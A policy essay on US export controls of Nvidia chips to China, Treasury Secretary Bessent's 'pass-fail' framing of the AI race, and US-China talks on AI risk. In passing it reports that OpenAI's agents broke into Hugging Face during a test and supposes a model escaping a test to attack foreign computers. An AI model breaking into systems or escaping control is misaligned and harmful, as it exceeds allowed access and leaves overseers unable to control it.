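Other critics worried more about the precedent than about the H20 itself. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, wrote that China had tried for more than 40 years to make American security controls negotiable, and that "they have finally succeeded." He expected allies to wonder why they should restrict their own sales to China, such as those of chip-making equipment, if Washington was willing to trade away its own restrictions. The allies' restrictions matter because the machines that make the most advanced chips come from the Netherlands and Japan as well as the United States.

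The 15% payment made the precedent worse. Paying the Treasury doesn't make a chip safer if it would strengthen China's military, and there is little reason to restrict the chip if it wouldn't. Bessent replied that the advanced chips were never for sale, and that the government needed to intervene because "unfettered trade" had been neither secure nor fair. His reply addresses the complaint about danger, at least if he is right about the H20, but it doesn't explain why the government should take a cut.

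Bessent welcomed Beijing's discouragement of purchases as a sign that China was "worried about the Nvidia chips becoming the standard". He may well have been right about the motive. But his strategy requires Chinese companies to become dependent on Nvidia, and it fails if Beijing foresees that dependence and blocks the purchases. Huawei would then get its protected market anyway, and Washington would still have shown that its controls are negotiable.

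### From the H20 to the H200

In November 2025, shortly after Busan, Bessent suggested that even Blackwell chips might be sold to China in 12 to 24 months, once Nvidia had newer chips that were far enough ahead. This differs from the old policy of holding China's capabilities at a fixed level. China would receive each generation of chips after a delay, so its capabilities would keep rising while the American lead, in theory, stayed about the same.

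Trump moved sooner, though with an older chip, when he announced on December 8, 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25%. The January 2026 rule that put this into effect limited the volume and required independent testing in the United States. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect its share as a tariff. That looks like an attempt to avoid the constitutional ban on taxing exports, since the government may tax imports. Mollman reports that Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal still called the arrangement "an unconstitutional export tax".

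Commerce had approved the sale of about 880,000 chips by May 2026, including 150,000 to Tencent, 75,000 to Alibaba and 43,000 to Baidu, according to PBS News. The Pentagon has linked all three companies to the Chinese military. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) says that some of Nvidia's requests relied on companies that might be fronts for smuggling. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

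In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of these chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing had its own licensing system by then. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that Beijing let the first deliveries go to Tencent and ByteDance in August. The US apparently allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia.

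Sales then rose briefly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). A 25% share of that would be $600 million, far more than the H20 deal produced. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, the sales would amount to about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number Commerce had approved. On November 17, 2026, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the chips. It also left Chinese data-center sales out of its next forecast, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026).

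### The truce in late 2026

Chips had become less prominent in the trade talks. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Greer said chip controls had not been a major topic. China may have had little left to ask for, since Washington had already allowed sales of H200 chips and China was buying few of them.

But export controls can affect a negotiation without being discussed in it. Mollman, citing Reuters, reports that the United States added no companies to the Entity List between October 2025 and mid-November 2026, the longest gap in more than a decade. The administration held back more than 100 candidates, including DeepSeek and the memory chipmaker CXMT, amid concern about tensions with Beijing. This complicates Bessent's complaint that Commerce had failed to list Megaspeed, because the administration apparently stopped adding companies partly to protect a truce that Bessent had negotiated.

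Bessent was pushing for tighter controls by then. *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that he challenged Lutnick at the White House over Megaspeed, although a Commerce spokesperson denied that this happened. In *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), unnamed sources say that Trump had approved action three times while Lutnick delayed. On November 12 Huang resigned from Nvidia after reports of his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying for China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and China's foreign ministry called the spying allegations groundless.

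The next day Bessent made his remark about allowing China nothing above the H100. A year earlier, he had been discussing when China might buy Blackwell. The remote-access rule that followed satisfied him, and it could matter much more to Nvidia than the H200 did. The investment bank Jefferies estimates that the rule could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-center revenue next year, according to Technopolis News.

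The Star's *China voices ‘serious concern’ over new US curbs in trade talks* (2026) reports that Beijing had already expressed "serious concern" about other new American restrictions in a call between Bessent and He. Even so, China extended its side of the truce by two months on November 9, a day before it was due to expire, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen ten days later and were friendly in public, but they left the disputes over AI chips and export controls open, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal among the main threats to the truce.

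In early December Congress pressed for an explanation of the sales. Huang answered lawmakers' questions on December 1 and 3, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Testimony Broadens Scrutiny of Nvidia’s China-Related Chip Risks* (2026). According to *US Commerce Secy Howard Lutnick will testify on NVIDIA exports* (2026), Lutnick at first backed out of a Senate hearing and agreed to a new date only after the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said he was prepared to compel him. Warren, who opposed even the H20 sales, is set to take over that committee in January 2027, the month China's extension runs out.

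## The AI race with China and the talks on AI risk

Bessent says that if China pulls ahead in AI, nothing else will matter. In 2026 he became the main American negotiator with China on the dangers of AI. By December the two governments had agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither had promised to slow its AI development. Bessent says they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

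### "Pass-fail"

Bessent took the phrase "pass-fail" from his friend Joe Lonsdale, a technology investor. He told CNBC in November 2025 that without AI leadership, "everything else we're doing will be put to the side," according to Hedge Fund Alpha. That same month he was discussing when China might buy Blackwell chips, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the United States must not lose the AI race.

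On June 23, 2026, Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us." *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports that he put this above worries about safety and jobs. His prepared speech, *American Economic Statecraft in the 21st Century*, listed AI as one of several "sources of national power", along with shipbuilding and pharmaceuticals, but did not include the remark about China getting ahead.

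Bessent was blunter in September, at an event held by the news site Breitbart. He said that if China "were to pull away from us on AI, then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Gonzalez (2026) points out in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* that Bessent said this a few weeks before Trump was due to meet Xi, so he may have been partly trying to look tough.

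The race can be all-or-nothing only if it has a finish line, or at least a point after which the loser cannot catch up. Bessent also assumes that the United States is ahead and that slowing down would give China the lead. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

### Whether the race has a finish line

The best argument that the race has a finish line is that AI can help build better AI. If the leading country's models speed up its AI research, it gets better models, which speed up the research further, and a lead of a few months could grow until no other country can close it. Bessent's phrase "pull away" fits this possibility well.

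But Bessent has also described a competition over adoption. In *Economic Security First*, a speech to the Economic Club of Dallas in early 2026, he said that the United States was in an "existential battle" for technological dominance and that the countries that adopt and deploy new technologies most effectively will shape the next era of growth. This kind of competition has no obvious end. A country that is slow to put AI into its hospitals and factories loses income every year, but it can still catch up later, as many countries did with electricity.

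China's government publicly rejects the idea that one side must win. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said in May 2026 that the two countries "need to work together" on developing and governing AI. One would expect the country that is behind to say this, so it is weak evidence of what Beijing believes.

A more serious objection is that both countries could lose. Tsinghua CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that AI could help small groups or even individuals misuse biology in ways that once only advanced state laboratories could. If someone used a model to start an epidemic, it would matter little which country had built the model. Framing AI as a race may also make such outcomes more likely, because each government can point to the other as a reason to take more risks.

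Bessent's strongest claim, that "nothing else would matter", therefore goes beyond what he has shown. He treats a permanent lead as certain and leaves out the dangers of AI itself. Still, a permanent lead is possible, and it would be so important that a government should take it seriously even at modest odds.

### How far ahead the United States is

The strongest public models are American, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run, are Chinese and some months behind the American ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a prominent example. The true gap may be wider, since the leading American companies have stronger models they have not released.

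The gap in chips is probably larger. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that on November 20, 2026, Bessent said China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips and the technology around them. He has an interest in saying so, because a large gap makes his chip policy look successful.

The American position looks weaker judged by whose models people use. A joint congressional report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models, and that no American open-weight model competes with them on both price and performance. Its foreword compares this with Huawei's telephone equipment, which small American carriers kept buying after Congress warned against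 it in 2012 because it was affordable and worked.

So Bessent is right that the United States leads, but on models the lead is a matter of months.

### What slowing down would cost

If the United States is six months ahead of China and stops for two months to fix a safety problem, it is still four months ahead, provided that China moves no faster in the meantime. If the United States alone paused for two years, it would lose its lead. Bessent's argument therefore works well against a long unilateral pause but much less well against a short one. "Pass-fail" is also an odd comparison for his purpose, because a student who is safely passing gains nothing by rushing.

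Nobody can measure the lead precisely, which is one reason for caution. A government that believed it had a six-month lead but really had two months could lose it by accident. A short pause might also turn into a long one if the safety problem proved hard to fix.

The calculation changes again if Chinese companies depend on American progress. Revell (2026), in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, reports that Bessent told Congress on September 15 that Chinese firms use distillation on closed American models, whose developers keep the numbers private. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains a new model to imitate them. The new model gains much of the stronger model's ability at far lower cost, and its developer doesn't need to see the stronger model's numbers.

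The House Homeland Security Committee supports Bessent's claim, concluding in its report that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities taken from American models. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) dismissed the claim in *美财长放话* (2026) as a revival of the "China AI theft" theory. Both sides have reasons to exaggerate, and Chinese companies most likely do a lot of both distillation and original research.

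To the extent that Bessent is right about distillation, though, his case against slowing down is weaker. When an American company releases a better model, its Chinese competitors can use that model's outputs to improve their own. Faster American progress would then speed up China's progress too, and an American slowdown would hold back both countries to some degree.

### How he wants to stay ahead

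Bessent wants the United States to build more data centers and the energy supply to run them. In Dallas he said AI infrastructure would be crucial to growth and national security. He also promised to look at how financial supervision could steer more capital toward energy, semiconductors and other strategic sectors.

The main obstacle is local opposition to data centers. State lawmakers are proposing limits on them at a record pace because of electricity costs, water use and noise, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*. Pennsylvania now requires developers seeking state permits to make binding commitments on energy affordability and the environment. The all-or-nothing argument is a poor answer to these complaints because, if nothing else matters, even a large rise in electricity bills would not count against a data center. A better answer would show how much computing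 power a particular project adds and who pays for its electricity.

He also favors light regulation. In Dallas he said that regulators had focused only on constraining AI in finance, when failing to adopt useful technology "is itself a risk". That is sensible, since a bank that avoids AI may be worse at detecting fraud. But his argument doesn't address how regulators should treat a model that could also help someone break into the bank's systems.

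His proposal for more American open-source models, a term often used loosely in AI for open-weight models, is newer. Congress was already considering a bill to promote them and to publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 as the event that forced a year of unsettled policy questions into the open. Bessent made his threat to sanction Chinese developers the same summer.

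More open American models would not stop distillation, and they would make copying easier because anyone could download the model itself. But they could win back customers who want a cheap model they can adapt and run on their own machines. This resembles his argument for selling Nvidia chips abroad, that it is better for the world to depend on American technology than on Chinese.

Open models also make another of his aims harder. In May 2026 he said talks with China would aim to keep powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, such as criminal or terrorist groups. But developers cannot take back a model they have published, and those groups can download it like anyone else. His proposal needs a limit on how capable an open model may be, or a way to remove its most dangerous abilities before release.

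### From payment systems to AI policy

In Dallas, Bessent named a major cyberattack on banks or payment systems as one of the two main dangers to the economy. The other was that Taiwan still makes more than 90% of advanced chips. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that advanced models then gave banks new reasons to fear an outage that would leave them unable to send money, and that these fears helped draw Bessent into AI policy.

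By June Bessent was calling himself "one of the point people on our AI policy". In September he told Congress that Anthropic's Mythos model was a step toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. News outlets reported that he might become the administration's "AI czar", but Trump rejected the idea on September 25, so Bessent kept his role in AI policy without gaining formal authority over the rest of it.

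Bessent's public comments on AI risk were mostly about who should be responsible for it. In September, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at no more than 10%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called on AI companies to slow down, and wanted governments to help coordinate the slowdown and make safety standards binding. Bessent replied on CNBC that companies were warning of extinction while asking for a "liability shield", which he called good business for them and bad business for Americans. He said the government would not provide one (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

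This is a good argument, because a company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, Bessent held the company's management responsible, and liability works well for that kind of case. It works much less well for the catastrophe he was discussing, since no company could pay for it and there might be nobody left to sue. Asking for binding safety standards is also different from asking for immunity, since a company can be subject to both standards and lawsuits, as carmakers are.

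Bessent added that AI companies "can slow down any time they want to". A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its competitors, which is why Amodei wanted governments involved. The remark also conflicts with Bessent's view of the race. If a Chinese lead would make everything else meaningless, the prospect of the leading American companies slowing down should alarm him, and he should not leave the choice to them.

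### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

U.S. and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, to discuss AI risk and safety (Watson, 2024, *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI*), but no further formal talks followed for about two years.

They returned to the subject when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said there that the two countries would set up a protocol on AI safety, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). A few days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

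In July Quartz (2026) reported that Bessent would lead the American side. The talks took place in New York in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). This meant that senior officials gave AI risk their attention, but trade negotiators are not an obvious choice for comparing methods of testing models. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call for delegations that combine senior officials with technical experts, citing the 2024 meeting, which stalled.

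At the New York talks, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Trump and Xi approved a version of it at the White House later that week. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) and Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) describe the summaries that both governments published. The information about later undertakings comes from Bessent's statements.

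| Undertaking | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Written, in the White House fact sheet of September | Written, in China's September release |
| Channel for AI incidents | Written, with no definition of an incident | Written, with no definition of an incident |
| Sharing methods of testing models before release | Bessent said on November 10 that he expected this | Not in the September release |
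| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent said on November 20 that the leaders had agreed | Not in the September release, though Xi said then that AI must develop under human control |

The September summaries match closely, except that the White House says both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese release uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. That difference is probably harmless. The lack of a definition of "incident" is more serious, because each government can decide for itself what counts as one. A model that escapes a test and attacks foreign computers presumably would count, but a model that escapes and harms nobody might not.

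China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said afterwards that the two countries would jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). But the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

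Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purpose on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also warned against "illusions" about the two countries' differences. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. Neither government's September summary provides for inspections or any other way to check that the other government is keeping its word.

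The military agreement announced after the Shenzhen meeting could be the most important of these, but its meaning is unclear. Bessent first said humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. Being "involved" could also mean anything from choosing the target to pressing a button when the computer recommends it.

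### Whether a race leaves room for cooperation

Bessent said on November 20 that keeping humans in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". Two countries can compete to build the best AI and still both want to avoid a war that a computer starts by mistake. Tsinghua CISS makes a similar case about cyberattacks, arguing that a distrustful government could mistake one caused by an AI system for deliberate escalation. In Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US-China dialogue*, a participant in a long-running unofficial dialogue between the two countries says that the dialogue rests on "mutual interest" and that the governments do not trust each other.

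Cooperation becomes much harder when a safety measure would slow development. If nothing else matters once the race is lost, then no safety measure that risks losing it can be justified, however dangerous the technology becomes. Bessent's position therefore allows warnings and exchanges of methods but rules out a joint slowdown almost by definition, even one that left the American lead unchanged. MacCarthy and Schonander would also keep the talks modest, but for the more practical reason that a narrow technical exchange is more likely to survive.

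Bessent argues that the American lead in AI makes the talks possible. In June, according to Seth, he said China was willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead", and he had said much the same in Beijing in May. The lead may be part of the reason, since China could hope to learn from American testing methods, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States was also ahead during the two years without talks. Rivals can also reach agreements when neither is clearly ahead. The Soviet Union agreed to limit its long-range missiles in 1972, when it had roughly caught up with the United States.

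If his explanation were correct, it would be worrying, because talks that depended on an American lead would end when China caught up, which is when an accident on either side could be most dangerous.

He also says that a technological lead is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Better American models can probably help find and fix weaknesses in software. But a lead doesn't stop American models from misbehaving, and an American company's agents carried out the Hugging Face attack. The country with the most advanced models is also likely to be the first to have new kinds of accidents.

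The incident channel is therefore the hardest test of Bessent's position. To give a useful warning, Washington would have to tell Beijing that an American model had got out of control, and perhaps how capable it was. An American official who thinks the race is all-or-nothing has a strong reason to delay such a warning, and so does his Chinese counterpart. Tsinghua CISS criticizes Washington for asking for talks on shared risks while adding sanctions and export controls, and Beijing for asking for technical discussions without publishing an agenda. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and agreeing there on what counts as an incident would not slow AI development in either country.
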